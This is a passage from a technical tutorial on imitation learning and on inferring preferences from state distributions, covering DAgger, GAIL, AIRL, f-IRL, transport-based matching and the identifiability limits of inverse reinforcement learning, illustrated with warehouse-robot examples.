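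This agrees with the earlier formula, divergence plus ambiguity, if the preferences are over observations and the agent's inferences are accurate. The entropy of an observation equals its ambiguity plus the information it carries about the state, so expected ln p plus the information bonus equals the negative of the sum of divergence and ambiguity. Millidge and colleagues use the same identity to argue that an agent seeks information because it minimises a divergence, and that an agent that only maximises expected ln p has no such drive. If the agent can see the whole state and predict the results of its moves exactly, the bonus is zero and only ln p remains.

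Shin and colleagues then replaced the fixed preference p(o) with p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ), the probability of an expert's next observation given the current one. An agent driving a mountain car can then prefer to roll backwards when it is at the bottom of the valley and to climb once it is moving fast enough. For each of three standard control tasks, they trained a network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from expert runs. On the mountain car, agents with a fixed preference for the goal position learned little, while agents with the learned preference succeeded. The information bonus did not significantly change the results, perhaps because there is little to find out in these tasks.

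Behaviour cloning did about as well as the new method on the mountain car task and better on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The new method beat an older form of inverse reinforcement learning on both tasks. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fairly simple tasks and that learning was unstable. Each set of demonstrations gives a single reward only because they define the reward as the logarithm of how likely the expert was to see a given state next. They claim that this removes the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, but the same demonstrations could still fit several different purposes.

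### Order and memory

The reversing robot example showed that a fixed distribution over single states can't express the order in which they should occur. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) explains that such a distribution treats the states at successive times as statistically independent. A reward on single states has the same limitation, so using ln p as the reward doesn't help.

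A timetable can specify some kinds of order, such as being at the far end by step ten, but it doesn't link the robot's position at one step to its position at the next. Suppose the demonstrations pass a long pillar in the middle of the aisle during steps five and six, half of them on the left and half on the right. The timetable gives 50 per cent left and 50 per cent right at each of those steps. A robot that was on the left at step five half the time and always switched sides by step six would match the timetable perfectly, but it would have to drive through the pillar.

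A distribution over *trajectories*, meaning whole sequences of states, gives those switches zero probability because no demonstration contained them. But estimating it takes far more data. With three strips and ten steps, a fixed distribution has three probabilities, a timetable has thirty, and a distribution over trajectories has 59,049, one for each possible sequence. A handful of drives is too few to estimate them all.

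The usual compromise is to assume that the next state depends only on the present one:

P(s₁, …, s_T) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(s_T | s_T₋₁)

For the three strips, this takes three starting probabilities and a table of nine transitions. The preferences that Shin and colleagues learned have this form, with observations in place of states. Preferences of this form would rule out reversing down the aisle, because the demonstrator never went from a later position to an earlier one. But they couldn't express a goal that depends on the whole history, such as visiting every shelf exactly once.

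Another option is to put the missing information into the state. A list of the shelves already visited would be enough for that goal. Kenny includes actions this way, by adding to the state a tag for the action under way. Kenny's agent has a model of whole sequences, and it both perceives and acts by minimising a single divergence from that model. For action, this objective differs from a form of expected free energy only by an entropy term.

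### Goals as generative models

A model of how sequences should unfold has the same form as a world model, but it describes what the agent wants. *On Goal-Models*, an essay from 2026, proposes thinking of intelligent agents' goals as models of this kind instead of as utility functions. One advantage is that we can then measure how far a goal is from a belief, for example with the KL divergence. A utility function and a belief are different kinds of object, so there is no distance between them to measure.

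The essay calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function scores any state of the world, usually based on a few simple features. Someone with a goal-model of a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to score a mediocre cathedral or to choose between a small chance of one design and a larger chance of another. The builder keeps correcting course, like a rocket locked onto a target, without calculating how bad each miss would be. The essay suggests that steering by a goal-model works best when the agent is near its goal. A high school student who wants to run a large company is too far away to steer towards it, and first has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed.

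A complete probability distribution is not local in this sense, because it assigns a value of ln p to every cathedral and so ranks all gambles between them, whether or not the builder has a preference. If the essay is right about such builders, a distribution estimated from their work would describe their preferences among buildings similar to the finished one, but its values for very different buildings would not represent any preference of theirs.

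## How is an agent trained to visit the states an expert visited?

The warehouse robot compared imagined futures with its preferences every time it had to act. A designer can instead train a policy in advance, so that the distribution of states it visits matches the expert's. A perfect copy of the expert's steering would achieve this, because the same actions from the same start lead to the same states. But behaviour cloning copies the steering imperfectly, and small errors in the actions can grow into large errors in the states.

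### Why clones drift

Suppose a clone of the aisle driver picks the wrong command in 1 of every 1,000 states that the driver visited. If the robot stayed in those states, the clone would average 0.1 mistakes over a run of 100 steps. But a mistake can put the robot in a state that is missing from the recording, where the clone's error rate may be much higher, and the next mistake can take the robot even further from the recorded states.

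*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If the clone's error rate in the expert's states is ε and a run lasts T steps, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε. T is squared because the clone can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and that mistake can spoil the rest of the run. In the aisle example, the bound is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. Mistakes do grow quadratically in some tasks, so no smaller upper bound based on the error rate alone can hold for every task.

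Ross and colleagues saw the problem in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A simple controller learned to reproduce a person's steering from the game's images. More laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar and contained little about how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained the same way often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations included no examples of getting unstuck.

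### Asking the expert again

Their remedy, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a clone on the expert's recording.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new clone on all of it, and repeat.

The bound becomes roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner visits. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the total loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. In the racing game, each round added one lap of data, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off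 the track.

DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that its advantage over cloning is often smaller than the classic bounds suggest. For a fixed number of demonstrations, their bound on how far a clone falls short of the expert grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. This holds if the clone maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the expert uses the same policy at every step, one the clone can represent. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for more labels cannot improve on this bound. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, clones trained on the same number of demonstrations did no worse on longer tasks. Foster and colleagues still think that cloning is probably unstable in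 some practical settings, and that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

Steering is harder to analyse than pressing buttons, because a clone almost never outputs exactly the expert's angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system being controlled is stable. The instability comes from feedback between the system and the imperfect clone. If each step enlarged a deviation by 10 per cent, one millimetre would become almost 14 metres after 100 steps. The paper also finds that demonstrations with good coverage avoid the problem, and gives preliminary evidence that more complex policies can too. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes having the policy commit to several actions at a time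 and collecting more exploratory data.

### Turning the mismatch into a reward

State-distribution matching lets the learner practise without an expert watching. The learner acts, an algorithm compares the states it visited with the target, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy. The comparison supplies the reward. With p for the target distribution and q for the learner's own, a natural choice is

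r(s) = ln p(s) − ln q(s).

The average of this reward over the learner's states is −D(q‖p), so raising it lowers the divergence. Suppose the driver spent 90 per cent of the recorded time in the middle of the aisle and 5 per cent on each side, while the learner currently spends 50 per cent of its time in the middle and 25 per cent on each side. The reward is 0.59 in the middle and −1.61 on the sides, so the learner moves towards the middle. If it then spends 99 per cent of its time in the middle and 0.5 per cent on each side, the reward becomes −0.10 in the middle and 2.30 on the sides. When the two distributions are equal, the reward is zero in every state.

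Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, built an algorithm directly on this reward. Its input is a target density, a formula that gives p(s) for any state. Their main purpose was exploration, so they mostly used a uniform target, but they suggest that a roboticist could give dangerous states a low probability. To use a demonstration, someone would first have to fit a density to it. The objective is to minimise D(q‖p), and the loop has three steps:

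1. Fit a density model to the states that all the policies so far have visited.
2. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning, with ln p(s) minus the log of the fitted density as the reward.
3. Add the states that the new policy visits to the collection, and repeat.

The final agent picks one of the stored policies at random at the start of each episode, because the newest policy alone may match the target badly. If a guard robot should divide its time equally between three aisles, the first policy might stay in aisle A, the second in B and the third in C, since each is trained to go where the earlier ones went too rarely. No single policy patrols all three aisles, but picking among them at random makes the robot spend equal time in each aisle on average across episodes.

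### Rewarding the learner for fooling a classifier

Fitting a density is difficult when states have many dimensions. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoided this with a method now known as GAIL. They first proved a result about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behavior. If the form of the reward is unrestricted, a policy trained on the inferred reward has exactly the expert's distribution over pairs of states and actions.

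Exact matching is a bad idea with a finite recording, however. Most possible pairs never occur in it, so the learner would have to avoid them simply for lack of data. GAIL uses a softer comparison. Its input is a set of the expert's states and actions. Its objective is to minimise the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and so stays finite, while also favouring some randomness in the policy. The loop alternates between two updates:

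1. Train a classifier on the expert's pairs and the learner's latest pairs, so that its output D estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert.
2. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increases with D, such as ln D.

The classifier replaces the density model because, as Burnwal and colleagues explain, the best possible classifier outputs

D = p / (p + q), so that ln D − ln(1 − D) = ln p − ln q.

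In the aisle example, D for the middle is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64, which again gives a reward of 0.59. This method doesn't require separate estimates of p and q.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) takes the same input and follows the same loop, with ln D − ln(1 − D) as the reward. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, interpret its objective as the KL divergence with the learner's distribution as the first argument. Their algorithm, f-MAX, generalises AIRL to a family of divergences. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, dispute this interpretation. They argue that AIRL approximates the KL divergence over whole trajectories with the expert's distribution as the first argument, using weights that may be biased.

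In their usual form, all three methods need the expert's actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) removes this requirement by giving the classifier pairs of successive states instead. These pairs also preserve some information about the order of states.

### Recovering a reward that lasts

GAIL's reward stops being useful once training succeeds. When the learner matches the expert, the best classifier outputs one half everywhere, so the reward no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones. A new agent cannot learn the task from that reward alone.

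Ni and colleagues wanted a reward that someone could keep and reuse. The input to f-IRL is either a target density or a sample of the expert's states, with no actions. The objective is a divergence between the expert's state distribution and the distribution that results from training a policy on the current reward. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, with a bonus for randomness, and record its trajectories.
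2. Estimate the ratio p(s)/q(s) for the states in those trajectories, with a density model or a classifier.
3. Adjust the reward's parameters θ by gradient descent on the divergence.

The main contribution of the paper is an exact formula for that gradient. For the KL divergence with the expert's distribution first, it is

gradient = −(1/αT) × cov( Σ p(sₜ)/q(sₜ), Σ ∇r(sₜ) ).

α is the weight on randomness, ∇r is how the reward changes with θ, and the covariance is over the learner's trajectories. Descending this gradient raises the reward for trajectories that pass through states the expert visits more often than the learner does. When the learner behaves very differently from the expert, few of its trajectories reach those states and learning is slow, so in practice Ni and colleagues mix the expert's trajectories with the learner's.

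With between 1 and 16 demonstrations, f-IRL outperformed the other methods on most of the simulated movement tasks tested. Its rewards were also used to train new agents whose bodies or surroundings behaved differently. f-IRL is guaranteed to recover the true reward, up to a constant, only if that reward depends on states alone. A driver who also cared about smooth steering would not meet this condition unless the state included the steering.

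### Measuring how far apart the states are

The methods so far compare probabilities state by state and ignore how close one state is to another. Suppose the driver never leaves the centre line. One learner always drives 10 centimetres to the left of the line and another 2 metres to the left. Neither ever visits a position the driver visited, so both have an infinite KL divergence, and a perfect classifier gives both a D of zero. The reward therefore doesn't show that the first learner is nearly right.

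The *Wasserstein distance*, or transport cost, takes into account how far apart states are. If we picture each distribution as a pile of earth, it is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. The two learners score 0.1 and 2 metres on this measure.

But straight-line distance can mislead too. A robot on the other side of a shelf may be only half a metre from the driver's path and still have a long way to go. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, address this by first learning a description of states in which distance reflects how easily the agent can get from one to another. The inputs are a single expert trajectory without actions and 10,000 pairs of successive states from random behaviour. The objective is to minimise the transport cost between the expert's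 and the learner's distributions over pairs of successive states. After learning the description, the algorithm freezes it and repeats this loop:

1. Let the learner act and record its pairs of states.
2. Train a scoring network to give high scores to the learner's pairs and low scores to the expert's, with a limit on how sharply the score can change between nearby pairs.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the score falls.

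Because of the limit in the second step, the difference in average scores is an estimate of the transport cost. The limit also means that a state close to those the expert visited gets a better reward than a state far from them.

Lack of overlap is a particular problem when the learner can't practise and has to learn from a fixed collection of other agents' behaviour. Qu, Li and Zhang (2026) point out that probability ratios become unreliable or undefined if the collection barely covers the expert's states. In *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, they instead use a diffusion model to learn a representation of short stretches of behaviour, and measure distances between them in that representation. Their method matched or beat earlier ones on a range of walking and object-handling tasks.

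### How much does matching help?

In 2019, Ghasemipour and colleagues investigated why matching methods such as AIRL beat cloning when demonstrations are scarce. Cloning matches only the expert's actions in the expert's states, whereas AIRL also matches how often those states occur. The two methods also put the distributions in opposite orders in the KL divergence. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers built FAIRL, a variant of AIRL that uses cloning's order but still matches states and actions together.

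They tested all three on simulated bodies that must run or hop, with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations from a trained expert. As is usual, they kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration. The table gives the total reward averaged over three training runs, with each policy taking its most likely action.

| Task | Cloning, 4 | AIRL, 4 | FAIRL, 4 | Cloning, 32 | AIRL, 32 | FAIRL, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
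| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 | 872 | 8,347 | 8,302 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 | 147 | 5,984 | 6,365 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 | 726 | 4,433 | 4,807 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 | 2,253 | 3,425 | 3,428 |

FAIRL did about as well as AIRL, so the order of the divergence could not explain the gap. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that matching the state distribution accounts for most of the gain. They took it as further support that DAgger, which also corrects the states a learner visits, got similar scores.

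Their conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the experiment shows. AIRL and FAIRL matched states and actions together, so the comparison does not show that matching states alone would have done as well. Both also used practice in the simulator, which cloning did not. In a separate experiment, the researchers matched states alone, using distributions they designed by hand. A simulated arm learned to trace a wave and to push an object, though it pushed much worse than an agent trained on the task's own reward. The researchers don't consider state-only matching to be imitation, because different policies can have the same state distribution.

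Discarding 19 of every 20 steps also made the task much harder for cloning. Four demonstrations of 1,000 steps each would leave only 200 examples. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that cloning is competitive with GAIL when both get the full recordings. The large gap in the table is therefore evidence about how the methods compare on very sparse data, but a person recording a robot would normally keep every step.

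Recent methods need even less data. Yang and colleagues gave each method one demonstration and a million steps of practice on four similar tasks. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100, the demonstrations averaged 106, and Yang and colleagues' method averaged 99 without seeing any actions. Without the learned description of states, it averaged 74. Matching successive states with a GAIL-style classifier averaged 39, and cloning averaged 5 despite having the expert's actions. GAIL averaged 2, but Kostrikov and colleagues note that it can need up to 25 million steps of practice, so a million may not have been a fair test.

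The learned description helped most when the agent started in an unfamiliar state. In a medium-sized maze, moderate noise in the starting state lowered the full method's score only from 145 to 143. Without the learned description, the same noise lowered the score from 118 to −17.

Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2026), in *Noise-Guided Transport*, tested matching on Humanoid, a simulated human body that is much harder to control. They train one network to imitate the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network on the expert's data, and to differ from them on the learner's data. The difference between the two outputs estimates a transport cost, and the policy gets a high reward where this difference is small. Their agent learned to walk from as few as 20 recorded transitions, even when the recordings left out the expert's actions. Cloning also performed very well when they gave it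 11 complete demonstrations, or about 11,000 examples. Matching needs fewer demonstrations than cloning, but it requires practice, which might be slow or dangerous for a real robot.

### Rewards with the wrong sign

A reward based on a classifier can favour long or short episodes whatever the expert did. Some versions of GAIL use −ln(1 − D), which is never negative, so extra steps can only add to the total. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from a start state to a middle state and then to the goal. The learner goes back to the start once before finishing.

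Moves from the start to the middle make up half of both the expert's and the learner's moves, so the best classifier gives them D = 1/2. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the learner's, so its D is 2/3. The move backwards has D = 0. The rewards are then 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, so the rewards encourage the learner to keep making the detour.

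The alternative reward, ln D, is never positive, so a learner can sometimes get a higher total by ending the episode early. A walking robot that matches the expert perfectly, with D = 1/2 throughout, receives −0.69 per step, or −69 over 100 steps. If it falls over after five steps, with D = 0.01 at each, its total is only −23. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the classifier easily recognises the learner, so most rewards are negative and learners often end the episode early.

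These biases can also make a method look better than it is. If falling ends the episode, an always-positive reward encourages the robot to stay upright even if the classifier has learned nothing useful. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to tell whether good performance comes from the learned reward. Yang and colleagues also use always-positive rewards, as do Blondé and colleagues. This could help on tasks where a fall ends the episode, but it can't explain good scores on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length.

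Kostrikov and colleagues fix the problem by treating the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward. If the expert never fell, the classifier learns that ending in a fall is typical of the learner, so the learner gets a low reward for falling.

### Classifiers that use irrelevant details

Camera images create another problem, because the classifier is trained to use any difference between the two sets of data. Suppose the driver recorded the aisle in the morning and the robot practises in the evening. Brightness alone then separates the expert's images from the learner's. The classifier can give every evening image a D close to zero, including those taken from the middle of the aisle. The reward then no longer depends on where the robot drives, so practice cannot improve the match.

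Blondé and colleagues note that the classifier's task can become trivial early in training, and that such methods need strong restrictions on the classifier to keep the reward informative. Limiting how sharply its output can change would help with small differences, but would not make the classifier ignore brightness and focus on position. Transport cost has the same weakness if the distance between two images depends on their brightness. The designer can record under varied lighting or remove brightness from the state, but only after recognising that brightness is irrelevant. The running and hopping tasks do not test for this problem, because their states are quantities such as joint angles and speeds.

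## What can a record of visited states get wrong about what the expert wanted?

The states in a recording depend on what the expert driving the robot wanted, but also on what the robot could do, what obstacles it met, where it started and what mistakes the expert made. An agent that uses the recorded distribution as its preferences absorbs the effects of all of these, because the distribution has only one number for each state and doesn't show how much each cause contributed to it.

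Suppose a driver in the warehouse wanted only to reach the far end of the aisle. The robot's top speed was half a metre per second, so if speed is part of the state, a faster robot given these preferences will also drive at that speed. Every drive began beside the loading door, so the floor there has a high probability and the agent will tend to linger on it. Because the driver steered by an off-centre camera, the robot stayed 20 centimetres to the left of the line, and the agent will too. The robot also spent ten minutes of an hour-long recording with a wheel jammed against a shelf, so that spot accounts for a sixth of the distribution.

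### When the shelves do the steering

The driver may also have kept to the middle because shelves blocked the sides. A simple model shows how this gets mixed up with a preference. Let b(s) be the share of the free floor that lies in strip s of the aisle, and U(s) how much the driver likes being there. Suppose the time the driver spends in each strip is proportional to

b(s) × exp(U(s)).

One driver has no preference, but the shelves stick out so far that the middle strip contains 90 per cent of the free floor. Another works where the three strips are equally wide, and likes the middle 2.89 units more than the sides. Both spend 90 per cent of their time in the middle strip and 5 per cent in each side strip. If someone clears the shelves away, the driver with no preference will spread out evenly, while the other will mostly stay in the middle. An agent that uses ln p as its reward will stay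 in the middle whichever driver it learned from. Apart from a constant, ln p equals U + ln b, where U is the driver's preference for a strip and b is the strip's share of the free floor, and the agent can't work out b from recorded positions alone.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies the same error in algorithms that infer a reward. In the paper's example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts, and the shopper buys the expensive one because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

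They also tested this on grids with lava patches and a goal square. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to do when they hear the word "goal". All of those routes were worse than one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person therefore demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed the person had rejected the lava-free route, so it inferred a badly wrong reward.

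Wrong assumptions about the person's options were not always harmful. When the best demonstration was available to the person and included in the robot's model, the harmful and helpful cases cancelled out on average if the robot was as likely to assume too many options as too few. The largest errors came when the robot wrongly assumed the person had the best option and also missed options the person did have. Shelves on both sides also limit a driver's options, and a robot that doesn't represent the shelves will treat driving down the middle as a choice.

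### Different driving, same distribution

Even if a recording reflects only what the driver wanted, very different behaviour can produce the same distribution of states. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of an expert who moves clockwise around a circle and an imitator who moves anticlockwise. Both visit every point equally often.

A robot can also match a moving driver by parking. If the state holds only the distance from the centre line and the direction the robot faces, a robot parked in the middle of the aisle matches perfectly. Adding the distance along the aisle distinguishes the parked robot from the driver within a single run, but a robot that parks at a different random spot in each run still covers the aisle as evenly, on average, as a driver moving at a steady speed. Adding speed to the state distinguishes them in this case too, because the driver moved at half a metre per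 second and the parked robot's speed is zero.

Recording the driver's actions removes the ambiguity. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that if two policies have the same distribution over pairs of states and actions, they visit the same states and act the same way in them. With μ for how often something occurs and π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s,

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / μ(s).

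If a driver was left of centre 5 per cent of the time, and was both left of centre and steering right 4 per cent of the time, then the driver steered right 80 per cent of the time when left of centre. A record of states alone lacks the 4 per cent figure, so it can't show how often the driver steered right there. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) points out that even matching states and actions together does not reliably recover the policy when researchers pool data from environments that respond differently to the same actions, such as dry and wet floors.

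Leaving out the actions still helps when the learner and the expert move differently. In *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Gangwani and Peng (2020) found that standard imitation methods got worse when the learner's actions had different effects from the expert's, and that their state-only algorithm was particularly effective in that case. To keep this benefit while ruling out reversing, some of the methods that Burnwal and colleagues survey match only the pairs of successive states that the learner can reproduce.

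In *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Schroecker and Isbell (2020) say that matching states is enough if some reward that depends only on the current state singles out the expert's behaviour. A reward for being in the middle of the aisle doesn't meet this condition, because parking, driving and reversing there all earn the same reward. A reward that grows towards the far end would meet it if only one way of driving earned the most. A preference for smooth steering would not, because it concerns actions. Schroecker and Isbell handle such preferences by adding the previous action to the state.

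Schroecker and Isbell also criticise the simulated running tasks on which researchers usually test these methods. Most of the reward in these tasks comes from forward speed, which is part of the recorded state. An agent can therefore score well by matching the expert's average speed without imitating the motion, so high scores are weak evidence that a method has captured what the expert was doing. When they removed the forward and sideways speeds from the state, matching states was still enough for the HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For the harder Humanoid, they included the expert's actions, which significantly helped the agent explore.

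### Averaging two safe paths into a collision

A designer usually has to summarise the recorded states with a formula, and a badly chosen formula can make the agent prefer a place the driver never went. Suppose a pillar stands in the middle of a wide aisle. Half the demonstrations pass it 1 metre to the left and half 1 metre to the right, and each path varies by about 10 centimetres.

The simplest summary is a single Gaussian, or bell curve, with the same mean and variance as the data. The mean is 0, which is the position of the pillar. The variance is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01, most of it due to the distance between the two paths. The height of the curve at the pillar, relative to its height at either path, is

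exp( 1² / (2 × 1.01) ) ≈ 1.64.

Under the summary, the pillar is therefore about 1.6 times as likely as either path, so an agent that maximises ln p will head straight for it. More demonstrations won't help, because they will only place the centre of the curve more precisely at the pillar.

A *mixture model* avoids this by adding several bell curves together. With one curve for each path,

p(x) = ½ N(x; −1, 0.1²) + ½ N(x; 1, 0.1²),

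where N(x; m, v) is a bell curve with mean m and variance v. The pillar is now about 4 × 10⁻²² times as likely as either path, which is effectively zero. The designer has to choose the number of curves, though, and the KL divergence between mixtures has no simple formula, so the planner must estimate it by sampling.

The same averaging can affect the agent's forecasts. The warehouse robot's planner fitted one bell curve to the five futures it predicted for each step. If some of those futures passed a pillar on the left and others on the right, the forecast would be centred between them, even if the preferences were a mixture. This error is harder to spot in a latent state than on a floor plan, because the point halfway between two lists of 128 numbers may not match any real view.

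### Agents that learned to seek holes

An agent can also build its preferences from a record of its own behaviour, without an expert. In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid and colleagues tried this on a frozen lake of nine squares. One square held a Frisbee, which gave a positive score. Another was a hole, which gave a negative score and trapped the agent. The agent started with no preference between positive, negative and neutral scores. At each time step it counted the scores it received, and these counts became its preferences.

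Suppose each of the three scores starts with a count of one at step 4. If the agent is in the hole at step 4 in five episodes in a row, the negative score will have six of the eight counts. The agent will then give that score a preferred probability of 75 per cent, so it will have a reason to go back to the hole.

In the simulations, some agents came to prefer holes because they had encountered them first, while others came to prefer the Frisbee. When the agents were also learning how the lake worked, they explored it at first but went straight to the hole after five trials.

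For Sajid and colleagues, an active inference agent succeeds if it learns and maintains a consistent way of behaving, so they don't regard this as a malfunction. They describe the hole-seeker as having learned what kind of creature it is, but accept that the result would be clearly undesirable for someone with a particular task in mind. The agent had no preferences to record, so the ones it learned came from where it happened to fall and its inability to climb out. A recording of a driver with a jammed wheel has the same defect, though a person can delete those ten minutes. R-AIF also learns from the agent's own runs but uses only successful ones, which requires someone to define success first.

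### Many rewards for one expert

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to isolate what the expert wanted by inferring a reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse two obstacles to this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

One is *partial identifiability*, the formal name for the problem that many rewards can explain one policy. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For any function Φ, we can add

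γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ without changing how the reward ranks policies. Over a long run, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

Other ambiguity matters as soon as conditions change. Suppose that on a slippery floor, a certain turn ends in the middle of the aisle half the time and against a shelf the other half. One driver values the middle at +1 and the shelf at −1, and another values them the opposite way. The turn is worth zero on average to both, so they drive identically. On a dry floor where the turn always ends in the middle, it is worth +1 to the first driver and −1 to the second.

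Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that no standard method can guarantee that an inferred reward will lead to the right behaviour under new dynamics, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the expert. Some rewards can still transfer, as f-IRL's did in tests where the agent's body was altered. Restricting rewards to simple forms can also rule out some of the counterexamples.

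The other obstacle is *misspecification*, which means using a wrong model of how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward. Most algorithms assume one of three models:

- The expert always takes the best action.
- The expert is "Boltzmann-rational", choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total future reward after the action and β sets how reliably the expert picks the better one.
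- The expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

Skalse and Abate work out which errors each model of the expert can tolerate. The model of a perfect expert can't tolerate any. With the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward will still have the right optimal policies if the real expert takes every action some of the time and the best ones most often. A driver with a bad habit may not meet this condition, because the habitual command can be more frequent than the best one. With the model that adds a randomness bonus, the inferred reward is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the error is in the size of the bonus.

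None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount factor or in the description of how actions change the state. Suppose a driver can stop at a nearby charging point or reach a better one ten steps further on, and always stops at the nearby one. If the driver's discount factor is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts 35 per cent as much as an immediate one, so the driver could choose the nearby charger even if it were less than half as good. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will weight the later reward at 90 per cent and conclude that the nearby charger is at least nine tenths as good.

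In these results, an inferred reward counts as correct only if it has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate expect that a slightly wrong discount factor would usually lead to a similar reward, but their 2023 paper doesn't analyse that case.

### What carries over to state distributions

A lemma in the 2023 paper extends the negative results to records of visited states. If a mistake about the expert misleads inference from the expert's policy, the corresponding mistake also misleads inference from anything calculated from that policy. The state distribution is calculated from the policy, so inferring the expert's preferences from visited states is just as sensitive to wrong models of the expert, wrong dynamics and wrong discount factors. The ambiguity also remains, because two rewards that lead to the same policy lead to the same state distribution. The parking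 and reversing examples show that state distributions add further ambiguities.

The Boltzmann model can tolerate an expert's errors because it compares how often the expert chose different actions in the same state. A record of visited states doesn't contain those choices, so learning from one doesn't automatically provide the same tolerance.

An agent that only matches states never infers a reward, so it can avoid these problems while it has the same body as the driver and works in the same aisle. It can then reproduce the driver's positions without any account of why the driver chose them. Skalse and Abate agree that for pure imitation, an inferred reward doesn't have to be the expert's true one as long as it helps. The problems return when someone moves the shelves. Treating ln p as what the driver wanted is itself a model of the driver, in which time spent in a state depends only on how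 much the driver likes it. That is wrong whenever some states are easier to reach than others, as the two drivers with the same record show.

### Good plans or bad ones?

Some ambiguity would remain even with better data and better models of the surroundings. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an expert as having a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

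A driver who keeps to the middle of the aisle may be someone who wants to avoid the shelves and steers well. The same driving fits someone who wants to hit the shelves and always picks the worst command for doing so, or someone who wants nothing and steers by reflex. Every reward fits the behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. Watching the driver in more aisles doesn't help, because all three explanations can predict the same driving in every aisle.

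We might hope that simplicity would settle the matter, since the shelf-hater sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that it does not help:

1. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. A description of both therefore can't be much shorter than a description of the policy.
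2. A trivial explanation needs little more than the policy itself. One has a reward of zero and a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward is. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and has a planner that takes the most rewarding action.
3. A realistic explanation also has to distinguish the expert's values from their biases, which makes it longer.
4. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few symbols. The driver who wants to hit the shelves and plans backwards is about as simple as the one who wants to avoid them and plans well.

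Part of this argument is informal, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they assume reasonable languages won't be like that. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the expert, which no amount of observation can supply. The argument applies equally to state distributions, since explanations that predict the same policy also predict the same visited states.

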